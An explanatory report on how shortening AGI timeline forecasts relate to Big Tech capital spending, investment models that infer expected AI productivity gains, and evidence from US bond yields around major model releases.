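# How shorter AI timelines changed investment, policy and AI safety work

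## What AI timelines are and how far they shortened

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a specified, very high level of ability, usually the ability to do most of the intellectual work that people do. Between 2020 and the end of 2026, the dates in the best-known forecasts moved decades closer. Over the same years, technology companies committed very large sums to data centres, governments set up bodies to test AI models and wrote laws about them, charitable funders and researchers changed their priorities, and some people changed careers.

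The new forecasts probably caused some of those changes. But AI systems also became far more capable in those years, and the companies selling them earned far more money. Either development would have changed behaviour even if nobody had held a view about 2030. How much the forecasts contributed on their own is an open question, and answering it requires being clear about what the forecasters were predicting.

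### AGI and transformative AI

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that is "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks", as Google (2025) put it when introducing a paper on AGI safety. Todd points out in *Do we already have AGI?* that this definition combines two sliding scales: the range of tasks a system can attempt and how well it does each one. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, for example, was strong but narrow. Any threshold on these scales is somewhat arbitrary. Human level is the natural choice, but one still has to decide which humans to use for the comparison.

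Organisations define AGI differently. OpenAI's founding charter defines it in terms of most economically valuable work. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song, Szegedy and colleagues, 2025) takes a well-educated adult as the standard and scores models against it using a psychological theory of human abilities. GPT-4 scored 27 per cent and GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 57 per cent. The DeepMind Institute, a forum for essays on AGI that Google DeepMind opened in September 2026, has a stricter definition than either. Its founders mean a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain, according to *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026).

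Because of these differences, well-informed people disagreed that same month about whether AGI had already arrived. After OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, the company's president, Greg Brockman, announced that the AGI era had begun, and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia agreed that AGI had arrived. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind who helped coin the term, thought the announcement premature. According to 凤凰网's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), a Chinese account of Legg's interview with the *Financial Times*, he doubted that Astra met even OpenAI's own definition.

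Transformative AI is a different target from a given level of capability, because it is defined by its effects: it means AI that changes the economy or human prospects at least as much as the industrial revolution did. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review that language models drafted and the human authors checked, separates three moments: when a capability first exists, when organisations put it to use, and when its effects become measurable across society. In American manufacturing, sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after the first adoption of electricity. Software spreads faster than electric motors did (ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months), which is a reason not to expect the same delay for AI. Still, a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts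 no major effect on jobs before 2045 could both be right.

### Why the median is not enough

A timeline is a probability distribution over possible arrival dates. People usually quote only its median, the date by which the forecaster thinks the chance of arrival reaches 50 per cent. The median is preferable to the average because anyone who puts some probability on "never" has no average date to report. But the median is only one point on the distribution, and it can hide the part that matters most to someone making plans.

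| AGI arrives | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| by the end of 2028 | 10% | 1% |
| 2029–2031 | 15% | 9% |
| 2032–2036 | 25% | 40% |
| 2037–2046 | 20% | 40% |
| after 2046, or never | 30% | 10% |

The first three rows add up to 50 per cent in both columns, so both forecasters would give 2036 as their median. But A thinks arrival within two years is ten times as likely as B does. If A moved another ten percentage points from the third row to the first, A's chance of arrival within two years would double to 20 per cent, but the median would stay the same. For a ministry deciding whether to start now on a safety law that takes two years to pass, the first row matters much more than the median.

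Real forecasts have this shape too. In a note to *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI*, the careers charity 80,000 Hours says AGI is more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than by 2030, but it gives each a probability below 50%. The charity's median is therefore after 2030, though it is unknown whether it falls before 2035.

### The size of the shift

The longest continuous record comes from Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit a forecast and the site combines the submissions into a community prediction. Two of its questions, both with unusually concrete definitions, have been open since 2020. The less demanding one is *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (Anthony, 2020). According to a 2023 summary by The Decoder, a technology news site, a single system must complete tasks that a typical college graduate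 finds easy, including doing the mathematics section of the SAT from a picture and getting through all 24 rooms of the old video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. It must also be able to explain how it works.

The harder question is Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (2020). To qualify, according to a summary on Longterm Wiki, a single system must pass a demanding Turing test (a conversation in which judges try to tell it from a person), show robotic skill, and score highly on an academic knowledge benchmark and a programming benchmark.

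| Date of forecast | Median for weakly general AI | Median for general AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | about 2051 | about 2070 |
| 2022 | October 2042 | |
| 2023 | January 2026 | |
| winter of 2024–25 | December 2026 | April 2030 |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| June 2026 | June 2028 | |
| second half of 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

The 2070 figure comes from Sarma and colleagues. The early figures for weakly general AI come from The Decoder, which reported that the 2023 median was about 25 years earlier than the early 2020 median. The other figures come from the site itself. The expected wait for general AI fell from about fifty years to about four, although it lengthened during 2025.

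The spread around the latest median is wide and lopsided. In the second half of 2026, the Metaculus community gave general AI a 25% chance of arriving by the end of March 2028 and a 25% chance of arriving in October 2036 or later.

It is unclear how far these numbers can be trusted. In 2023, forecasters gave January 2026 as the date for weakly general AI, but that date passed with the question still open. The Metaculus median was December 2026 in late 2024 and had slipped to June 2028 by June 2026. The slip may have as much to do with the question's odd list of requirements as with any shortfall in ability, since few laboratories have a commercial reason to master an Atari-era game. Sarma and colleagues think that checkable criteria make such forecasts earlier, because a narrow target is easier to meet than the broad idea behind it. The robotics requirement has the opposite effect, because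 a system could do most intellectual work without being able to assemble anything.

Surveys of AI researchers show a smaller and more sudden movement. They usually concern high-level machine intelligence, which Sarma and colleagues describe as machines outperforming humans at every task, a stricter standard than "most tasks". Katja Grace and colleagues, in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2018), reported a 2016 survey in which researchers gave a 50% chance of reaching it within 45 years, by 2061. That date moved one year earlier, to 2060, in the 2022 survey, and another thirteen years earlier, to 2047, in the 2023 survey.

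The dates in the 2023 survey depended heavily on how the question was worded. When the organisers asked about the full automation of labour, the median answer was 2116, down from 2164 the year before. That was 69 years later than the median for machines outperforming people at every task, although such machines could presumably do every job, so the two dates ought to be close together. Both medians moved earlier between the two surveys, and that shift is a more reliable finding than the dates themselves.

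A third method starts from computing power. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 *Biological Anchors* model used the human brain as a reference point to estimate when developers would be able to afford enough computation to train transformative AI. Its median estimate was about 2050. Sarma and colleagues report that later analyses using newer trends in this type of model produced central estimates around 2030.

People have long suspected that forecasts always put AGI about twenty years away. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of past predictions, based on a small dataset, in which forecasters tended to place it 15 to 25 years ahead whenever they were asked. The 2023 survey's estimate of 24 years fits that pattern, but the Metaculus median of late 2026 and recent statements from DeepMind's founders do not.

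Demis Hassabis, who now chairs the laboratory, said in October 2026 that AGI was two to three years off, which points to late 2028 or 2029. He attached no probability to the forecast. Earlier in 2026 he had said three to five years, according to Kanchwala (2026) in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, though other outlets give different figures for his earlier forecast. His definition of AGI is demanding because it requires the full range of human cognitive abilities. As a test, he proposes training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it can work out general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915.

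Legg does give probabilities, but for an easier target. In an interview that The Decoder covered in *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, he defined minimal AGI as an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. To qualify, a system would have to pass a broad set of such tasks, and then human teams with full access to its workings would have to spend months looking for a weak point without finding one. Legg saw a 50 per cent chance that such a system would arrive by 2028. 凤凰网 reported that he still held to that figure in September 2026, although AI models had improved markedly by then.

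Hassabis expects AGI at least a year or so sooner than Legg under comparable definitions, although both seem to give a date around 2028. Legg's date is for minimal AGI. He expects full AGI, which would include achievements such as new scientific theories, three to six years later, and full AGI is much closer to what Hassabis has in mind.

### Belief, capability and commerce

A baker might buy a second oven for any of three reasons, and a neighbour who sees it delivered cannot tell which. If customers are already queuing out of the door and today's sales will pay for the oven, the purchase is a commercial effect. If a new oven can make good croissants unattended, which the old one never could, it is a capability effect. If the baker has heard that a railway station will open at the end of the street in two years, it is a belief effect, because only the baker's expectations have changed.

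The same division applies to AI. The commercial effect is the part of a change in behaviour caused by present revenue, orders and customer demand. The capability effect is the part caused by what AI systems could already do, and the belief effect is the part caused by changed expectations about future AI. Measuring the belief effect exactly would require comparing what a company or government did with what it would have done with the same AI models and revenue but the expectations of 2020, which nobody can observe. The three parts also do not have to add up to the whole change, since the baker might need both the news of the station and the better oven before spending anything. A striking new model can change revenue, capabilities and expectations at once, so telling the effects apart depends on finding cases where one of these changed and the others did not.

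Some direct evidence suggests that beliefs about timing can change decisions. Sarma and colleagues describe policy exercises from 2024 in which participants' recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had, even though the same AI models were available to all of them. But the recommendations had no real consequences, and a real budget might have changed less.

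Beliefs about when AGI will arrive can affect decisions in three ways. Most obviously, people act on their own expectations. People who doubt that AGI is near may also act because a rival seems to believe it and could get ahead of them. For example, a laboratory may speed up because it supposes a competitor expects AGI soon, and a government may act because it is worried about another government's plans. Finally, even sceptics may act to win support from people such as investors or voters. A company may invest in AI because it thinks shareholders expect it to, or a minister may announce an AI policy because voters seem worried.

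On the last two routes, people can act without holding a short timeline themselves. Asking executives and officials in confidence when they expect AGI would therefore miss part of the belief effect, even if they answered honestly. This also complicates the use of public forecasts as evidence. Hassabis and Legg help to lead a laboratory that competes for staff and money, and rivals and investors read what they say. Their forecasts may be sincere, but forecasts can change what other people do even if they are insincere or turn out to be wrong.

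## How expected AI progress becomes capital spending

Five American companies account for the vast majority of spending on AI infrastructure: Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. Most of this is capital expenditure, or capex, which is spending on assets that last for years, in this case mainly data centres, their chips and their power supply. Capex always involves a forecast, because a company that buys a server in 2026 will still need customers for it in 2030. It is harder to establish how much of the recent increase depends on a forecast of AGI or something close to it.

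### What the five companies spend

The figures below come from *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026), a June 2026 working paper by Jessica Wachter, a finance professor at the Wharton School, and Jonathan Wachter of the investment firm Point72. The Wachters compiled them from company filings and management forecasts.

| Capex, $ billions | Amazon | Alphabet | Microsoft | Meta | Oracle | Total | Total as a share of US GDP |
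|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 64 | 31 | 24 | 31 | 5 | 155 | 0.6% |
| 2023 | 53 | 32 | 28 | 28 | 9 | 150 | |
| 2024 | 83 | 53 | 44 | 39 | 7 | 226 | 0.8% |
| 2025 | 132 | 91 | 65 | 72 | 21 | 381 | 1.2% |
| 2026 (forecast) | 200 | 180 | 175 | 135 | 65 | 755 | 2.4% |
| 2027 (estimate) | 285 | 255 | 250 | 195 | 105 | 1,090 | 3.4% |

Spending was flat in 2022 and 2023, then grew by 51 per cent in 2024 and 69 per cent in 2025. No company had given a formal figure for 2027, so Wachter and Wachter estimated that row from contracts, leases and revenue targets. The series is a little rough because Microsoft's financial year ends in June and Oracle's in May, and because the totals include warehouses and offices as well as AI equipment.

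The four largest spenders invested more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84 per cent more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). By the autumn, they had further raised their expected spending for the year to $720–740 billion, from about $640 billion when it began. Adding Wachter and Wachter's $65 billion for Oracle brings the total to $785–805 billion, or about 2.5 per cent of US GDP. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027, and Alphabet expects its capex to "increase significantly". Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will probably spend a combined trillion dollars that year.

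The shares of GDP can mislead because they divide the companies' worldwide spending by one country's output. Klein (2026), in *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom*, counts only American investment. Business spending on computers, telecoms equipment and data-centre buildings reached 2.5 per cent of GDP in the third quarter of 2026, up from an average of 1.3 per cent between 2009 and 2024. On that measure, the boom amounts to a little over one per cent of GDP. Wachter and Wachter put the peak of the late-1990s telecoms boom at about 1.5 per cent of GDP in total. The effect of the AI boom on American growth is smaller still, because much of the hardware is imported (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, 2026).

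### Investment as an implicit forecast

Sarma and colleagues treat the capital spending of the big technology companies as an implicit forecast of AI progress, separate from surveys and prediction markets, because a company loses money if it builds data centres for customers who never come, whereas survey respondents lose nothing if they are wrong about AGI. They also note that the sums far exceed those of earlier AI booms. In the 1980s, investors and governments backed expert systems, programs that applied hand-written rules, but the most ambitious project of that period, Cyc, received only about $500 million over a decade.

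Sarma and colleagues see several weaknesses in this signal. The biggest investors are often the companies that make the boldest claims about AGI, so their spending does not independently confirm their forecasts. They may also invest because they fear falling behind a competitor or have few other investments that look as attractive.

A more basic problem is that Sarma and colleagues assume the companies invest because they expect transformative capabilities, when the spending is supposed to be evidence of that expectation. A cloud business with enough ordinary customers could justify a great deal of building without expecting transformative capabilities. To use capital spending as evidence of a company's beliefs, one has to work out what the company would need to believe to spend that much.

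### What the spending implies

Wachter and Wachter attempt this calculation. They divide the economy into an AI sector and everything else. Output in the AI sector, Y, depends on its productivity z and its stock of capital K:

Y = z^(1−α) × K^α

In the model, the capital share, α, is 1/3, so doubling capital alone raises output by only about 26 per cent. Productivity, z, stays the same in most years, but each year there is a probability p that a rare boom will multiply it by e^ξ, where ξ measures the size of the boom. Managers have to choose next year's capital knowing p but not whether the boom will come.

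A company keeps adding capital until the last dollar's worth only just pays for itself. In Wachter and Wachter's calibration, that dollar has to earn 40 cents a year. Investors require a return, r, of 15 cents, and another 25 cents covers depreciation, δ, because the equipment lasts about four years. Solving this condition for K gives the capital stock that companies want:

K* = z × (αΩ(p) / (r + δ))^(1/(1−α))

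where Ω(p) = (1−p) + p × e^((1−α)ξ)

Expectations enter the model only through Ω, the probability-weighted average of what a unit of capital will earn, relative to what it earns today. A boom has probability p and would multiply those earnings by e^((1−α)ξ), while without a boom they would stay the same. If managers think a boom is impossible, Ω equals 1 and expectations about the future don't affect what they build.

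Wachter and Wachter estimate the size of the boom by treating 2022 as a normal year, in which $155 billion of capex only replaced worn-out equipment. At 25 per cent depreciation, this implies an existing stock of $620 billion. The five companies' capex for 2024 to 2027 totals $2,452 billion. In the model, companies expand to the new desired stock in the first year and spend the other three replacing what wears out. For that to cost $2,452 billion, the stock has to grow by a factor of about 2.7. Desired capital is proportional to productivity, so productivity must have grown by the same factor, which makes ξ about 0.99.

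The result describes the productivity gain that managers expect, provided they are not knowingly wasting money. The true gain could be far smaller. In slides on the same work, Wachter and Wachter list three ways this could happen: a bubble in which all managers are too optimistic, a technology that stops improving, or companies that each invest sensibly given what the others are doing but together build too much.

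### A change in belief with no change in AI

The formula makes it possible to calculate how much a forecast alone could add to spending. Suppose that AI models, customers and revenue all stay as they are, so that z is constant, but managers who had thought a boom impossible now see a 50 per cent chance of one next year. With α = 1/3 and ξ = 0.99, a boom would multiply the earnings of existing capital by e^0.66, or about 1.93. Then:

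Ω(0.5) = 0.5 + 0.5 × 1.93 = 1.47

The exponent 1/(1−α) is 1.5, and 1.47 to the power of 1.5 is about 1.78. Companies would therefore want 78 per cent more capital, even though no AI system had improved. In Wachter and Wachter's figures, the desired stock rises from $1,669 billion to $2,966 billion. Other probabilities give the following results.

| Chance of a boom next year | Rise in desired capital |
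|---|---|
| 10% | 14% |
| 25% | 37% |
| 50% | 78% |
| 75% | 122% |
| 100% | 169% |

Annual spending reacts more sharply than the capital stock because companies have to buy the whole difference between the current stock and their target. Replacing worn-out equipment on a stock of $1,669 billion costs about $417 billion a year. If companies also had to reach the higher target within that year, they would spend $1,715 billion, about four times as much. Wachter and Wachter calculate that if no further boom came and managers then lost confidence, putting its probability at only 4 per cent a year, capex would settle at about $441 billion a year, well under half of their estimate for 2027.

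The last row of the table shows why nobody could tell from capex alone whether companies have just had a boom or are certain of one next year. When p = 1, Ω becomes e^((1−α)ξ), and raising this to the power 1/(1−α) gives e^ξ, or 2.69. A boom that has already happened multiplies z by e^ξ, which also multiplies desired capital by 2.69. So companies that are certain of a boom next year want exactly as much capital as companies that have just had one.

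A larger boom can make up for a lower probability. By the same formula, a 50 per cent chance of a boom that multiplied productivity by 4.9 would justify the same capital as a boom that had already multiplied it by 2.7. So would a 10 per cent chance of a boom that multiplied it by 33.

Wachter and Wachter assume that the boom has already arrived, so they treat all capex from 2024 to 2027 as a response to a rise in productivity before 2024 and keep the probability of another boom close to zero until 2028. They admit that this is unrealistic, since managers in 2025 could surely see that more progress was possible, but it lets them infer the size of the boom directly from the spending. If companies spent some of that money in anticipation of later progress, they note, the boom so far must be smaller. Their estimate cannot show that expectations of future AI had no effect on spending, because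 they assumed so from the start.

Other data could help to distinguish the two cases. If the boom had already arrived, the AI sector's output would have risen by 93 per cent before companies installed any extra capital. If companies were only expecting the boom, output would not have risen yet. Wachter and Wachter write that the boom is "in investment data, but not yet in productivity data", which fits an expected boom at least as well as one that has happened. Growth in cloud revenue, however, suggests that the boom has arrived. Amazon (2026) reports that sales at its cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), were 39.3 per cent higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier.

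In the simple version of the model, a boom before 2024 should have produced a burst of about $1,200 billion in capex in the first year, followed by much lower spending. Actual capex was instead $226 billion in 2024 and then accelerated every year. Managers may have become steadily more confident about future AI, or they may have wanted the extra capacity from the beginning but been unable to get chips and electricity quickly enough.

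### How much growth the companies are betting on

Wachter and Wachter also estimate what the spending implies for the American economy. They assume a 50 per cent chance, in both 2028 and 2029, that another boom of the same size will follow in the next year, which gives three scenarios by 2030.

| Scenario | Further booms | Probability | Extra GDP from AI by 2030 | AI's share of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
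| Moderate | 0 | 25% | 5.4% | 8.0% |
| Transformative | 1 | 50% | 19.7% | 19.0% |
| Singularity | 2 | 25% | 58.2% | 38.7% |

These are cumulative gains over about seven years, so even the highest averages 8.3 per cent a year. The economist Daron Acemoglu looked at which tasks AI can take over and estimated that it would raise productivity across the economy by about 0.7 percentage points in ten years, far less than the lowest of these gains.

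Only the 5 points in the moderate scenario come from the investment data. The rest of the range, up to 58 points, depends on the 50 per cent probabilities, which Wachter and Wachter chose because they represent the greatest possible uncertainty. They support this choice by citing the wide spread of AGI forecasts on Metaculus and in the 2023 survey of AI researchers. Using the upper figures as evidence that investors expect AGI soon would be circular, because the probabilities behind those figures were motivated partly by AGI forecasts.

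Even the singularity scenario falls short of what some AI leaders predict. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, now expects what he calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" around 2028. Wachter and Wachter treat this as equivalent to 300 million extra workers who each produce $175,000 a year. Together they would add $52 trillion to annual output, about 22 times what the AI sector would produce after 2027 in the model.

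By the formula above, managers who were certain that productivity would rise 22-fold next year would want 22 times as much capital, or about $37 trillion, which is more than the United States produces in a year. A 10 per cent chance of that rise would more than double the capital they wanted, while a 1 per cent chance would add only about 10 per cent. The two forecasters described earlier shared a median of 2036, but one gave AGI a 10 per cent chance of arriving within two years and the other gave it 1 per cent, so they could reasonably build very different numbers of data centres.

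Actual capex is much lower than it would be if managers were confident in Amodei's forecast and free to act on it. They may be unable to buy as much equipment as they want, though. The formula assumes that companies can buy any amount at the same price, but in October 2026 Microsoft lowered its expected capex for the year by $5 billion because outside suppliers had delivered capacity late.

### Spare cash and the fear of losing

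Surplus cash, a simpler explanation for the boom, fits the early years better than the recent ones. Free cash flow is the cash left over from a company's operations after capex. Fitzgerald puts the combined free cash flow of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta at $62 billion in the year to September 2026, down from $209 billion a year earlier. Amazon's went from an inflow of $14.8 billion to an outflow of $42.4 billion. The main reason was a $94.8 billion increase in purchases of property and equipment, which the company attributed primarily to AI, according to Newsroom America's *Amazon Posts Record 13.9% Operating Margin as AWS Sales Jump 39%* (2026).

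Large profits still make the spending possible, but they do not explain why a company would keep spending after the surplus ran out. At the end of September, Alphabet had also committed to future purchases worth $924 billion, more than four times its expected capital spending for 2026.

The companies also do not seem to be spending simply to please their shareholders. Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, reported that Alphabet's shares fell by almost 13 per cent after its October results, their worst day ever, and that Amazon's fell by about 7 per cent. Both companies also missed analysts' forecasts for revenue and earnings, and Google's search business was slowing, so capex was only part of the bad news. Even so, neither company cut its spending plans. Hoffman (2026), in *Hyperscalers won’t stop spending until shareholders make them*, expects only shareholders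 to rein in the spending.

Fear of losing to a rival is another plausible explanation for the spending. In a race where the winner takes nearly everything, each company invests as if it might win, and together they build more than the market can use. Wachter and Wachter tested an extreme version of this by repeating their calculation as if each company expected to be the only survivor. The implied rise in productivity ranged from a factor of 2.0 for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle. Even a company that expected to win everything would therefore have to expect a large improvement in AI to justify its spending.

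Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, does not expect a single winner. He thinks six to eight AI models could each handle at least 95 per cent of workloads within two to three years, and says "there is not one tool to rule the world" (Millward, 2026, *Amazon Q3 Earnings*). Amazon has a commercial interest in this view, because its Bedrock service sells access to many competing models. It also fits what Amazon builds. Klein notes that Amazon and Oracle have chosen to sell computing capacity to others, while Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft are also building capacity for their own AI laboratories. A winner-take-all race to AGI is a more plausible motive for those three than for Amazon, the largest spender.

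### What executives say they are spending for

When executives explain capital spending to investors, they mostly cite customer demand. Jassy said on Amazon's October call that the company was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds and that "Customers are gobbling it up" (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, similarly said, "We still have demand that exceeds supply."

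Besides present demand, Jassy cited expected growth. He called AI "a once in a lifetime opportunity" and predicted that AWS would grow by more than 40 per cent in both 2027 and 2028. He also expects its annual revenue to pass a trillion dollars within five to ten years. From the current rate of $184 billion, that requires growth of about 40 per cent a year if it takes five years, and 18 per cent if it takes ten. The forecast is ambitious, but it is about a cloud business and does not require AGI. Jassy also told investors that it might be more convenient to spread the capex over 25 years, but that the opportunity would not last that long. Amazon's spending therefore depends partly on a belief about timing, though the belief is about when customers will choose their suppliers rather than when AGI will arrive.

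Meta can point to less current demand because its data centres mainly support its own products. Its management told investors that Muse, its family of AI models, was very expensive to run. They expected it to become more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year, and to be highly profitable if such improvements continued. By Meta's own account, the return on this spending depends on technical progress that has not happened yet.

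Fitzgerald counted how often executives said "superintelligence" on the October earnings calls. Amazon's and Alphabet's executives never used the word. This is weak evidence about what they believe, because they were speaking to shareholders who worry about cash and find signed orders more reassuring than a theory about machine intelligence. It does show that they thought they could defend capital spending of $200 billion a year without mentioning superintelligence.

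### Whose expectations are behind the orders

Contracted demand is the best-documented alternative to belief in AGI as an explanation for the spending. AWS had an order backlog of $578 billion, at least double the level a year earlier, according to 鲍's report on Amazon's conference call, *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*. The backlog equals about three years of AWS revenue at the current rate. In *Investor scrutiny of the AI spending boom is rising*, Subhani (2026) expects demand for chips and data centres to keep the boom going despite investors' doubts.

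An order for computing capacity is only as reliable as the customer's reason for placing it, and some of the largest customers are AI laboratories. Wachter and Wachter base their 2027 estimate for Amazon partly on commitments to supply OpenAI with two gigawatts of computing capacity and Anthropic with five. At their rate of $12.5 billion per gigawatt, those seven gigawatts would cost nearly $90 billion to build.

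These customers do talk about AGI and specific dates. According to Sarma and colleagues, Anthropic predicted in 2025 that powerful AI would emerge in late 2026 or early 2027. Amodei has said the industry could be spending trillions of dollars a year on infrastructure by 2028 or 2029. Anthropic is also beginning to develop its own data centres, and told prospective shareholders that it expects its capital spending to rise significantly.

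Amazon can therefore build a data centre for the purely commercial reason that it has an order to fill, even though the customer placed that order partly because it expects much more powerful AI within a few years. Amazon's accounts would record only the demand. The sellers also have financial ties to these customers. Carpinelli and colleagues note that Microsoft invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI between 2019 and 2023, and that Amazon and Google both hold stakes in Anthropic. Some of the money the laboratories spend on computing may have come from the companies that sell it.

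## What bond prices reveal about investors' expectations of AI

Company accounts show what a handful of technology firms are doing with their money. To find out whether investors in general expect AI to change the whole economy, economists have looked at US government bonds. A Treasury bond pays a fixed sum however AI develops, but its price depends on how much people will give up today to have that sum later. That amount ought to change if people come to expect either extraordinary wealth or an early death from AI.

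A bond's yield is the annual return to someone who buys it and holds it until it matures, so yields rise when prices fall. A bond that pays $100 in 20 years costs about $67 at a yield of 2 per cent and about $55 at 3 per cent. Ordinary Treasuries pay a fixed number of dollars, while Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities, or TIPS, pay more if consumer prices have risen. The yield on TIPS is therefore close to a real interest rate, or the return after inflation. Traders measure small changes in yields in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point.

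Shares in AI companies are harder to interpret. Nvidia's share price could double because investors expect it to sell twice as many chips, even if they think the rest of the economy will carry on as before. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) point out in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* that a belief in transformative AI would not necessarily push shares up. An AI catastrophe would make shares worthless. A benign boom would raise profits but also interest rates, and higher interest rates reduce what future profits are worth today.

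### Why expecting transformative AI should raise interest rates

Chow and colleagues consider two extreme outcomes. In one, AI raises world economic growth above 30 per cent a year. In the other, it causes human extinction. Their argument that investors who expect either outcome should drive real interest rates up has five premises:

1. An extra dollar is worth less to people who are already rich.
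2. People who expect to be far richer in 20 years therefore have less reason to save for that time.
3. People who expect to be dead in 20 years have no reason to save for it either.
4. When people save less, borrowers have to offer a higher real interest rate to attract money.
5. Investors who foresee either outcome trade on it, so bond prices take their expectations into account.

It follows that if investors expected transformative AI within 20 years, 20-year real interest rates would already be high. In its simplest form, the relationship is:

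r = ρ + g/σ

Here r is the real interest rate and g is the growth rate of consumption. ρ measures impatience, including any risk of not surviving, and σ measures how willing people are to move consumption from one year to another. Chow and colleagues set ρ at 1 per cent and σ at 1. With these values, growth of 1 per cent gives a real interest rate of 2 per cent, and growth of 30 per cent gives 31 per cent.

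The prediction is much weaker if investors think transformative AI is possible but not certain. Suppose growth has some chance of staying at 1 per cent for 20 years and then jumping to 30 per cent for ten, and otherwise stays at 1 per cent throughout. With the same values of ρ and σ, the 30-year real yield would be roughly as follows.

| Chance of the boom | 30-year real yield |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% |
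| 10% | 2.3% |
| 25% | 2.9% |
| 50% | 4.1% |
| 100% | 10.9% |

A small chance of an AI boom has little effect on a bond's price because the bond keeps its full value if no boom comes. A 10 per cent chance of a boom can therefore lower the price by at most 10 per cent, and the same limit applies to a 10 per cent chance of extinction.

In an interview recorded on 31 March 2026, Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin put the 30-year real interest rate at 2.75 per cent. This was the highest in 20 to 25 years, but he considered it within historical norms and far below what investors would demand if they were confident of 30 per cent growth. On the assumptions in the table, a rate of 2.75 per cent is consistent with about a one-in-five chance of a boom. It is equally consistent with no chance at all if the rate without AI would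 also be 2.75 per cent, and that rate depends on many other things, including monetary policy and government borrowing. The level of interest rates is good evidence that investors are not sure of an imminent boom, but it does not rule out a probability high enough to matter to a government or a laboratory.

Long-term real rates were lower in January 2023, when Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first published the argument. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within 30 to 50 years or financial markets were radically underestimating how soon it would come. If the second is true, the fifth premise is false.

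The first premise is also open to doubt. If people mainly want to have more than their neighbours, a boom that makes everyone richer will not make an extra dollar matter less. The same is true if AI leads to new goods that people badly want, since money would buy things in 2045 that it cannot buy today. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) makes a related objection, that "economic growth" is not one thing. Chow and colleagues accept that rates might not rise in these cases, though the prospect of extinction would still raise them.

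Uncertainty about growth lowers interest rates, the opposite of what expected growth does, because people who think AI might make them either rich or destitute will save more in case they end up destitute. In the formula, uncertainty subtracts Var/(2σ²) from the real rate, where Var is the variance of growth. With σ at 1, a standard deviation of ten percentage points lowers the real rate by half a percentage point.

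The historical evidence mostly supports the link between growth and interest rates. Chow and colleagues found that higher long-term real rates in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada tended to be followed by higher growth over the next 10 to 20 years. Earlier research, much of it on short-term rates, had found a weak or even negative relationship. The evidence also covers only a narrow range of growth rates, since none of these four countries has come close to 30 per cent.

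### Yields around 30 model releases

A change in bond yields on the day of AI news is easier to attribute to AI than the level of interest rates. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) applies this idea in an event study, which compares price movements around dated news with movements at other times. The July 2026 version covers 30 dates on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model, from the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 to GPT-5.2 in December 2025.

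Andrews and Farboodi followed yields from 30 trading days (about six weeks) before each release to 30 trading days after it. Sixteen of the 30 releases came in 2025, so many windows overlap. They therefore used a regression that estimates the typical change in yields for each day relative to a release, in which a day that falls in two windows counts towards both. Adding up the daily estimates gives the total change.

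They also needed to know whether each release was good or bad news about the pace of AI. They compared the median forecast on the Metaculus question about the first general AI system 15 trading days before each release with the median 15 trading days after. The median moved earlier around 17 releases and later around 13.

Yields fell by an average of more than ten basis points at some maturities, and the decline persisted six weeks after the release. It came mainly from the 17 releases around which the expected AGI date moved closer. Corporate bond yields also fell around those releases, while the S&P 500 and Nvidia's shares mostly moved no differently from usual.

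Andrews and Farboodi checked whether luck could explain the result by drawing 5,000 random sets of dates, each with the same number of dates in each calendar year as the real releases, and repeating the analysis on each set. This permutation test assumes that laboratories choose their release dates independently, but one laboratory's release may well lead another to release sooner. Andrews and Farboodi therefore ran a second test that keeps the real pattern of release dates and shifts the bond data by up to 199 trading days in either direction. The table gives the resulting p-values. Each is the probability of a change at least as extreme as the observed one if releases had nothing to do with yields, adjusted for the number of different bonds tested.

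| Releases | Permutation test, 15 days either side | Permutation test, 30 days either side | Shift test, 15 days either side | Shift test, 30 days either side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 0.039 | 0.132 | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| 17 with an earlier AGI date | 0.007 | 0.040 | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| 13 with a later AGI date | 0.976 | 0.744 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Economists usually want a p-value below 0.05. The results for the shorter window mostly meet that threshold, but the six-week fall across all releases does not meet it in either test after the adjustment. The shift test also uses less data, because it must leave out releases after early July 2025.

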